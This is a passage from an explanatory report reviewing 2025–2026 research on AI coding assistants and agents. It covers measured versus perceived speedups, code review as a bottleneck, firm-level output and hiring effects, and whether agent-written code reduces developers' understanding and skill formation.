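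An outside analysis of METR's data suggests that developers' forecasts of time savings were partly right. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found that AI cut time by about 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, by 5% on the others, and by 6% overall.

TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and did not calculate the figures' uncertainty, so the 20% illustrates how much selection could plausibly change the estimate and is not a corrected result. If the missing tasks included many like the 20-hour one, the true saving could be larger.

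After random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining times without AI would be too short, which would understate AI's benefit.

Agents also made time harder to record. If a developer started an agent, worked on something else for 20 minutes and then came back, counting the whole 20 minutes would make AI look slower than it was. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how much documentation they wrote. Comparing times doesn't account for this or for whether a project would accept the result.

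### Asking people about speed and value

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they record perceived speed, which can differ from measured speed. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

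Both answers can be honest. Suppose a programmer would normally spend a day fixing a bug. With an agent, the programmer fixes it in half a day and spends the other half building a dashboard that would have taken two and a half days by hand. The programmer has done three and a half days' work in one day, which is 3.5 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only a convenience, worth a fifth of a day's usual work, the day's output is worth just 1.2 times as much as usual.

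Programmers may do many such tasks only because AI has made them quick. Estimates of speedup compare the time taken with AI to the time the work would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have done it that way. The value of the work is closer to what an employer wants to know, but respondents find it harder to estimate.

Even the answers about value may be too high. The median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way then, and its participants were taking longer with AI without realising it. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so both results could be true, but the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be.

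METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, or AI may have been less useful for their work.

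The sample wasn't representative either. METR found many participants through GitHub, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Agents keep a record of each session, which offers another way to estimate speed without a control group. A researcher at METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, all from January 2026. The calculation was:

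time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The researcher estimated the time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute periods and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each period counted only once, even if the person was running several agents at the same time.

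The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The researcher treats these as a loose upper limit on how much AI raised their productivity, because several parts of the method inflate the factors.

The model's estimates of time without AI are probably too high. The researcher compared 34 of them with estimates by staff members. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, but were more often too long than too short. The model's estimates also assumed a general software engineer, while METR's staff mostly did work they specialised in and could have finished sooner. When several staff members estimated their own gains for a few days, every answer was lower than the transcript method's figure.

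The measure of time spent with AI is also crude. It misses the time when someone reads the agent's code for ten minutes without typing, and it counts a full ten minutes when someone types one short message and leaves.

As in the survey, some of the work might not have been worth doing by hand. The researcher had details of eight pull requests from one staff member, who would have skipped about half of them without AI. That half made up roughly 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If those skippable pull requests had no value, a factor of 4 would mean that each hour with the agent produced about 2.1 hours' worth of needed work.

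The transcripts also leave out everything people do without an agent. If coding became four times as fast, someone who used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings could finish the same work in five hours, an overall speedup of 1.6 times. Other people's work can also limit the benefit. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that gains in coding productivity only partly carried over to the output of whole firms.

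In the transcripts, the person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. If running agents in parallel saves time, METR's trials missed some of the benefit because they timed one task after another. But the researcher couldn't establish that running more agents caused the higher factor, and the extra tasks might have been less valuable.

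### Designing a better trial

No randomised trial appears to have reported how much faster developers work with the agents of late 2026. METR is considering several designs, each of which would solve one problem but leave or worsen another. If the researchers choose the tasks, developers can't hold any back, but the work may become as artificial as the toy web server. If the researchers randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, nobody can avoid AI on particular tasks, but those assigned to work without it have even more reason to drop out. A short, well-paid trial might persuade more of them to stay, but it would cost more.

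A trial with set tasks took place at an Indian IT services company in July and August 2026. Participants worked with no AI, a weaker model or a stronger one, according to the trial's registration, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026). The main outcome is the share of a task's requirements that they met, not the time they took.

The trial will test whether AI helps less when the requirements must be picked out of an interview transcript, which is closer to how developers often learn what a customer wants. It will also test whether people with more expertise gain more from AI, the opposite of what Peng et al. and Cui et al. found with early versions of Copilot. The same models also attempt every task alone, which will show how much the person adds.

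## Does faster coding lead to more finished software?

Faster coding seems to lead to somewhat more finished software, but the gain is much smaller than the increase in code. Two large studies compared developers or firms before and after they adopted coding agents. In one, developers opened 65% more pull requests but released only 20% more software. In the other, firms' pull requests rose by 23%, with no clear increase in finished work.

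Writing code is only one stage of software development. A team also has to decide what to build, test the code, review it, merge it with colleagues' work and release it. An assistant that speeds up only the writing leaves this other work to do, and can add to it if it produces more code or code that is harder to check. The stage that limits how much a team can finish is called a bottleneck.

### When review takes longer

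Suppose an assistant halves the time it takes to write a change but makes the review take half as long again. The effect on the total depends on how long each stage took before:

| Hours before | Total before | Total with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 writing, 2 reviewing | 8 hours | 3 + 3 = 6 hours |
| 4 writing, 4 reviewing | 8 hours | 2 + 6 = 8 hours |
| 2 writing, 6 reviewing | 8 hours | 1 + 9 = 10 hours |

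The total falls if writing used to take longer than reviewing, and grows if reviewing used to take longer.

Even when the total time per change falls, a team may finish fewer changes. For example, a team might spend 40 hours a week writing code and 8 hours reviewing it. If each change takes five hours to write and one to review, the team finishes eight changes a week. If the assistant cuts writing time to 2.5 hours but raises review time to 1.5, each change takes four hours instead of six. The team can now write 16 changes a week but review only about five in its eight hours, so about 11 are left waiting for review.

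The team can fix this by moving ten hours a week from writing to reviewing. It would then write and review 12 changes a week, 50% more than before. So whether the team benefits from faster writing depends partly on how it divides its time.

Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that after the software company Assembled adopted coding agents, its engineers felt much faster and opened more pull requests, but merged only slightly more. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16. In response, the company built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes.

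### Evidence from 718 firms

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, looked for the same pattern across many companies. The August 2026 version of their paper uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, such as code changes, meetings and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026.

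The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had it with firms that didn't yet. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March and firm B waits until September. By August, weekly pull requests have risen from 100 to 130 at firm A and from 100 to 110 at firm B. If firm A would also have risen to 110 without agents, the agents added 20 pull requests a week. Economists call this method a staggered difference-in-differences design.

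That assumption could be wrong, because Firm A might have started a big project in March that would have increased its pull requests anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended on how long firms spent on security checks, legal approval and small trials, and that this probably had little to do with how fast the firms were growing.

They estimated the effects of assistants and agents separately:

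| | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant |
| Employment | No significant change | No significant change |

These are averages for whole firms, including developers who didn't use the tools, so regular users may have gained more.

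A task counted as finished once its code was in use. Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become bigger, which would hide a gain in output. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

The results for agents rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. An increase of 10%, which many firms would welcome, is still possible, but finished work did not increase as much as the amount of code did.

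Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This suggests that each change needed more attention, not just that reviewers had more changes to look at.

Developers may also have spent some of the saved time on work that these measures don't count. In a post about an earlier version of the paper, Jellyfish suggests that developers may be testing more thoroughly or cleaning up old code. This could make the software more reliable without adding any features.

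Chen and Stratton updated the paper again in November 2026, with data up to August. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) writes that the new version supports the view that developers now produce code faster than people can read it.

### Fewer new hires

A firm can also benefit from faster coding by doing the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton's estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

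A change in hiring can also be hard to see in headcount, because new hires are a small part of a large workforce. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied hiring at 5,414 companies that already used GitHub's business service. Each company had a regular contract review date, set before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. Adopting Copilot was easier during a review, so some companies got it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

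Among companies that adopted Copilot earlier because of these dates, it reduced technical hiring by 29% after a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. The companies had 8,000 employees on average, so 16 fewer hires a quarter made little difference to headcount. No more people left than before.

The study ends in mid-2025 and mostly reflects inline completion and chat. It doesn't show whether the companies produced as much software as they would have with the extra staff.

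### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured their output at six stages. The last stage was a release, which is a packaged version of the software for people to use. These are the changes 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each tool:

| | Inline completion, 2022 | Agents working alongside the developer, 2025 |
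|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The gain shrinks at almost every step from lines of code to releases. An agent may write far more lines than a person would for the same feature, so the huge increase in lines is a poor measure of useful work. But releases also rose much less than commits or pull requests, and wordy code would not inflate those two counts in the same way.

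MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) gives the study's overall figures as 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases. The researchers added the effects of successive tools to get these totals. The 30% is the sum of a 10% gain among developers who adopted inline completion in 2022 and a 20% gain among those who adopted agents in 2025, not a gain observed in one group.

The percentages also weight every developer equally. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although their combined total rose only 11%. With agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

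The increase in releases also varied by tool. It was 29% for Claude Code users, but close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex and of the GitHub Copilot agent that works alongside the developer. People who chose different tools may have been doing different work, so the difference doesn't show that Claude Code caused the larger gain.

### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. So a team with plenty of code but no time to review it can't release much more.

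Suppose the output of one stage grows by a factor of A and people put the same effort into the next stage as before. With the values that best fit the results for inline completion, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

If developers write twice as much code, A is 2 and the formula gives 1.43, or 43% more changed files. Using 1.43 as the new A gives 25% more commits. Repeating the calculation gives 17% more pull requests, 11% more projects and 8% more releases. An unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9%.

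The researchers call the model highly stylised. They chose its two values to match the inline completion results, so its close match to those results is not independent evidence for the model. The model also keeps human effort fixed at each stage, but a real team can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

When the model assumed that agents only add code, it underestimated the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with these later stages, for example by summarising changes. If agents also become good at review and release work, more of the gain could reach users.

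### More apps, but no more use

A release is finished software, but people may not want it, so Demirer and colleagues looked at new apps in four online stores. On Apple's App Store, developers released 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new apps rose less on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, and changed little on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

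Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may be poor. Good apps may also go unnoticed because people have limited time to look for them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The figures also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which can be very valuable even with only ten users.

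### How the two studies compare

Neither study assigned AI by chance, unlike the trials of individual speed, but they have different weaknesses:

| | Chen and Stratton | Demirer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Work records from 718 firms | Public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers |
| Comparison | Firms that adopted AI earlier or later | Adopters and similar developers a year earlier |
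| Finished work | Completed tasks and projects | Releases, plus new apps and their use |
| Pull requests with agents | +23% | +65% |
| Finished work with agents | No significant change, at most +12% | +20% |

People often try a new tool when they are about to do more work, which can make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that don't use AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting increase in commits. Those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits. Docker may have helped them, but even if the whole 23% came from developers already planning to do more work, it would explain only a small part of the 109% increase with agents.

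The comparison with the previous year also cannot separate the agents' effect from that of anything else that may have made developers more active in 2025 but not in 2024.

Chen and Stratton compare whole firms, so bursts of individual activity affect their estimates less. They also measure the kind of work that companies pay for. Their study is therefore the better guide for an employer, although a firm may make other changes when it adopts AI, and these could also affect the estimates.

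The two results for finished work differ less than they appear to, because a 20% gain among people who use agents could be much smaller when averaged over a whole firm. Both studies also found that code increased more than finished work, despite their different data and methods.

### What an organisation should measure

An organisation that counts only code or pull requests can miss a bottleneck. In the invented example with the review queue, the team wrote twice as many changes but finished a third fewer.

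He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached this target in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the rise. The added pull requests were also larger, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces.

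But the load on each reviewer doubled too. Within months, automated tools were reviewing more of the changes than people were. The target measured the extra merges but not the extra work for reviewers, or whether the automated reviews were good enough.

MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises managers to find out where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there. For a software team, this means recording how long each change spends being written, waiting and being reviewed. Counting releases and the faults that users find afterwards also helps, because a team can shorten its reviews by checking less carefully.

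Developers notice effects that these records don't show. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about Copilot. They found that 86% were satisfied with it, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

The two answers had a correlation of only 0.34, so differences in reported time savings account for about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied although they saved no more than half an hour a week. More than 100 saved over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. A company that asked only one of the questions could easily misjudge the answer to the other. The researchers therefore recommend combining several kinds of measure, as the SPACE framework also does.

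The researchers also interviewed 11 people at the bank and identified six things to consider:

- whether developers can solve more problems without asking for help
- how much frustration and mental effort the work involves
- how many tasks they complete
- how easy their code is for colleagues to review
- whether they keep and develop their technical skills
- whether they feel the work is their own

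The last two may take years to show up in a company's results. Someone who accepts code without understanding it might finish more tasks this month and struggle to repair the program next year. The interviews can't show how often this happens, but they suggest what a longer study should track.

### Why the results are hard to compare

A typical study uses only about five of the 187 measures that Wittig and Mailach counted across 45 papers, and studies of the same question often use different ones. One study might measure how long a task takes, another whether developers feel faster, and a third how many pull requests they open. All three may report that productivity improved, but nobody can average their results to find out by how much.

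Measures with similar names can differ too. One study may measure the time until a reviewer approves a pull request, and another the time until someone merges it. If approved changes then wait two days to be merged, the same reduction in review time will be a larger percentage improvement in the first study than in the second.

The type of measure also affects how good AI looks. Wittig and Mailach classified 167 results from the studies that explicitly examined productivity:

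| | Positive | No effect | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers reported | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| What researchers measured directly | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

Some papers supplied several results, so these percentages don't represent independent studies. The two rows also cover different outcomes, and developers may be right about benefits that a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

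Part of the difference may come from how researchers word their questions. If a survey asks developers whether they agree that AI improves their productivity, those who disagree may mean that it makes no difference or that it slows them down. A scale from "much slower" to "much faster", with "no difference" in the middle, would separate the two.

The studies also include little information about the conditions behind their results. Wittig and Mailach found 44 factors that researchers had discussed as possible influences on productivity, such as experience and the difficulty of the task. 38 of these appeared in only one paper each, and 21 of the 44 came from METR's first trial. So when two studies disagree, readers often cannot tell whether the tools, the people or the tasks caused the difference.

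## Should an assistant give insight or write the code itself?

People usually get more done when an assistant writes the code, but they tend to understand it less well and learn less. The better kind of help therefore depends on whether they will need that understanding later. Most of the experiments lasted an hour or two and many used students, so they can't show how weaker understanding affects people's work over years.

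### The argument for insight

The argument for giving insight is that after a programmer accepts a suggestion, someone has to check the code and later fix or extend it, which requires understanding it. Programmers learn how code works by working on it, for example by choosing an approach and finding out why a first attempt fails. Finished code lets them skip this, and if it seems to run, they have little reason to look closely. An assistant should therefore offer explanations, alternatives and partial solutions, and leave some of the work to the programmer.

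*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of coding agents should aim for users' understanding as well as finished tasks. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for office and design software.

Suppose a programmer wants to add a reset button to a browser game. An agent would edit the files and report that the button works. An assistant designed for insight might explain that the game stores the board and the current player separately, and that both must return to their starting values. It could show how to connect a button to a function, then leave the programmer to write the function.

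An assistant can also give insight without holding back code. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes a tool that translates generated code back into plain language, so the user can see what the code is about to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents write simpler code and encourage people to look at it before sending another request. Ordinary suggestions can also give insight, as when participants in the first Copilot study said wrong code could point them in the right direction.

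People often sum up this view by saying that AI should assist programmers, not replace them. That slogan joins three claims, and each requires different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Programmers produce better software now if they take part in the work | Correctness, working time and the cost of later changes |
| Taking part keeps programmers skilled | How well they work without the assistant, ideally months later |
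| Companies will still need programmers | Hiring, and how much agents can do alone |

### Do people understand code that an agent wrote?

Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board. Half were randomly assigned an agent that edited their files. The others got a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

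The students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from any short extract in the question:

| Question | Average score with the agent | Average score with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
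| What does this part of your code do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was in how well students recognised their own code, which may depend more on memory than on understanding. The gap in explaining what the code does is harder to attribute to memory. But the two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is probably the task closest to maintenance work. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that students with the agent understood how the website behaved without knowing the code behind it.

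Memory also explains part of the result in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). Right after a programming session, 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. Forgetting a line matters less than forgetting the reason for it, because a programmer can look the line up.

RDEL's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes an experiment in which participants who had used AI did significantly worse on questions about why they had written the code in a particular way, but not on questions about where the code did something. When participants wrote a set of tests, the median completeness score rose from 42.5 without AI to 100 with it, while the median code ownership score fell from 100% to 67%.

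Balepur and colleagues also tested whether weaker understanding made the code harder to build on. The students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help them. Those who had started with the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −16 to +24).

The researchers' statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out. The agent's more complete code raised scores on the second task by about 18 points, and the students' weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. If so, the agent gave students a better starting point but left them less prepared to use it. The model can't prove that weaker understanding caused the lower scores, because students who understood their code better may also have differed in other ways.

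### Do people accept code without reading it?

Many of the students with the agent put little effort into directing it. In 79% of their prompts, they copied the requirements from the task description. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." The seven students who had at some point approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for the six who had let changes go through by sending another prompt. These groups were small, and the more careful one had known more about web programming at the start.

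*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to a first job. Ten undergraduates added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, each building one feature without Copilot and then a similar one with it. The first part of the feature took an average of 21 minutes without Copilot and 14 with it. Students passed an average of 4.2 tests without it and 6.3 with it. Because everyone worked without Copilot first, some of the improvement may have come from getting to know the application.

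Several students worried that they didn't understand Copilot's suggestions or how the suggestions fitted into the project. One said that Copilot "just kind of gave me the answer". Others found that it helped them see where to make a change. The six students who passed fewer tests in total spent more of their coding time pasting code from the chat than the other four did. Pasting may have hurt their work, but weaker programmers may also have needed to paste more.

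Professional developers report similar problems. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional practice, links incomplete checking of AI-generated code to a loss of ownership and understanding. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do. A developer at BNY Mellon told Chen and colleagues that "if the code just works, then you just accept it".

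Developers can know something about code without reading every line. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* also found that developers can understand code through their team's shared conventions. If every page in a project saves data in the same way, for example, a developer can predict much of how a new page works. This could help explain why some of the most successful developers in Qiao and colleagues' study rarely opened the source code.

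Awan tested the related worry that developers become complacent and do less when agents seem reliable. The study found no evidence that its 669 developers reduced their productive effort after their projects started using agents. Their coding effort stayed stable, and all three measures of testing improved slightly.

This is good evidence, from real projects, that developers don't simply sit back. But Awan measured activity in the projects' records, which don't show what anyone read or understood, so developers could work just as hard as before and still know less about their code. An agent can also write tests and long descriptions, so an increase in either may not mean that people did more.

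### Guidance compared with full automation

Khurana and colleagues compared guidance with automation, although their participants weren't programming. Twenty people worked in Google Sheets and in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. They used two assistants the researchers built. AutoCopilot tried to do the whole task from a written request. GuidedCopilot gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the relevant buttons, and offered to automate simple steps such as sorting a column.

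People did far better with guidance:

| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| People who fully completed the Sheets task | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who fully completed the Figma task | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average share of the Sheets task completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the Figma task completed | 20% | 55% |
| Attempts at trial and error, all participants | 192 | 89 |

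Most participants also felt more in control with GuidedCopilot, and 16 of the 20 said it helped them learn the steps. The researchers didn't test what they had learned.

The weakness of this comparison is that AutoCopilot often failed. If a request had several parts, it might carry out only one of them, or colour a whole spreadsheet when the user wanted only the values above 40 in one column coloured. Khurana and colleagues designed it to fail as real assistants did at the time. The study therefore shows that guidance is better than automation that keeps going wrong, because guidance lets people continue the task themselves, but not that it is better than automation that works.

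Despite these failures, six people preferred AutoCopilot. Most were computer science professionals, and one explained, "I don't care about how to make shapes in Figma." This person wanted a template to improve, which is similar to how some programmers use Copilot's suggestions. Guidance has little value to someone who doesn't want to learn the task and can easily judge the result.

### The case for letting an agent write the code

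The argument for having an assistant write the code is that people want working software, and an agent can often produce it when advice would not. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, 20 students who regularly used Copilot tried OpenHands, a coding agent, for the first time. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience. In April and May 2025, they spent up to 40 minutes with each tool on the same type of task, such as fixing a bug in an existing project. Copilot offered completions and chat but couldn't work on its own.

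Participants solved 25% of their tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. The success rate more than doubled, though the paper describes the gain of 35 percentage points as a 35% increase. The researchers chose tasks that existing agents couldn't solve alone, so the participants were still contributing something.

Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of participants' own time with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. The study had only 20 participants, so these averages cover about five successes with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. Including the time when OpenHands was working alone brings its average to 27.9 minutes, so a developer saves time only by doing something else during the wait. Three of the paper's four authors worked at All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands.

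Participants' understanding didn't improve in the same way. 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). One participant asked OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another was surprised to find ten new files with more than a thousand lines each. But a third participant said the agent had helped them understand an unfamiliar project while working on it. The researchers asked for these impressions but didn't test anyone's knowledge.

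Whether weaker understanding outweighs the time saved depends on what happens to the code later. Suppose an agent saves a developer an hour on a new feature, but each later change takes the developer an extra 15 minutes because the code is unfamiliar. After four changes, the developer has lost the hour they saved. If nobody changes the feature again, or the agent makes the changes equally well, the developer keeps the whole hour.

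The main challenge to the argument for insight is that people most need to understand code when they have to repair it without help, and agents can now do much of that work. Balepur and colleagues reply that AI may be unavailable, for example during an outage or on confidential work, and that developers also have to explain their code to others and prevent serious mistakes. These are good reasons for someone to understand important code, but a script that a person will run once doesn't require the same effort.

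Understanding also helps people get more from AI. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) suggests that AI lets people with a medium understanding complete changes that similar people without AI fail to make. It also found that careful planning and a thorough understanding of the project mattered as much as the AI's help, and it calls for tools that do more to explain code.

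If the person who submits code doesn't understand it, someone else may have to. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, 2025) studied open-source projects after Copilot arrived. Less experienced contributors produced more, but the code needed more rework to meet the projects' standards. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. The study didn't measure understanding, so the extra work may just reflect the larger volume of contributions.

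Users often prefer finished code. Some developers in METR's second trial wouldn't give up AI even for a paid study. Balepur and colleagues asked students who had used only the chatbot how much they would like different assistants for a new task. On average, they rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. But they gave their highest rating, 4.1, to being able to switch between the two, so a tool doesn't have to offer everyone the same kind of help.

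### What keeps people skilled

Understanding one program is different from learning a skill that applies to the next. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) tested learning in a randomised trial for Anthropic. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run.

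Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and write a complete solution on request. All the participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points instead of 17.)

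AI didn't save much time in return. The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The gap may understate the benefit, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions. The median participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think that solving these errors independently helped people learn. Among participants who used the assistant's code, typing it out instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores. People therefore seem to learn from thinking about the problem rather than from typing the code.

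The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
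| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. The two who scored highest had let the assistant write the code and then asked it about the code, which suggests that getting finished code doesn't have to prevent learning. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more interested in Trio or quicker to learn.

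If the pattern holds, an assistant could preserve learning by prompting people to ask such questions. Shen and Tamkin note that ChatGPT has a study mode and Claude Code has learning and explanatory modes. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) cites a study in which students lost less when their assistant gave hints instead of direct answers. Users have to find such modes worth the effort, because anyone in a hurry can switch them off.

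Other evidence on learning is mixed. In the interviews about junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Some also valued AI as a tutor that adapts to the person asking. *Repair as Representational Work* cites an experiment with 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which a code generator did not harm learning.

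Shen and Tamkin's trial lasted about an hour, and the participants didn't need Trio for their jobs. It shows that people can learn less about a new tool when they use AI, but it doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. The participants used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because they require even less participation from the user.

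Usage data from companies can't yet answer the long-term question. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use contain millions of observations but don't measure what people learned. Experiments measure learning, but they have had at most about a thousand participants.

### Will companies still need programmers?

None of these experiments measured demand for programmers. Participants in *Code with Me or for Me?* rated OpenHands as more competent than a human programmer, yet on average they preferred to continue with Copilot. These are the opinions of 20 people about a 2025 agent, so they are weak evidence of whom companies will hire.

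Whether an assistant gives insight or writes the code doesn't determine how many programmers companies will need. Raymond and Dillon found that companies hired fewer technical staff after adopting Copilot, which they used mostly for inline completion and chat. An assistant can therefore leave programmers in charge of the code and still reduce hiring, because each programmer gets more done. Agents that write nearly all the code could also increase demand for programmers, if cheaper software leads companies to build much more of it.

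AI assistance may affect what programmers have to know. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, 12 of 13 accounts described junior developers no longer asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI answers those questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. Someone has to learn these subjects well enough to answer the next group of juniors, and a company that hires fewer beginners will have fewer people able to do so.
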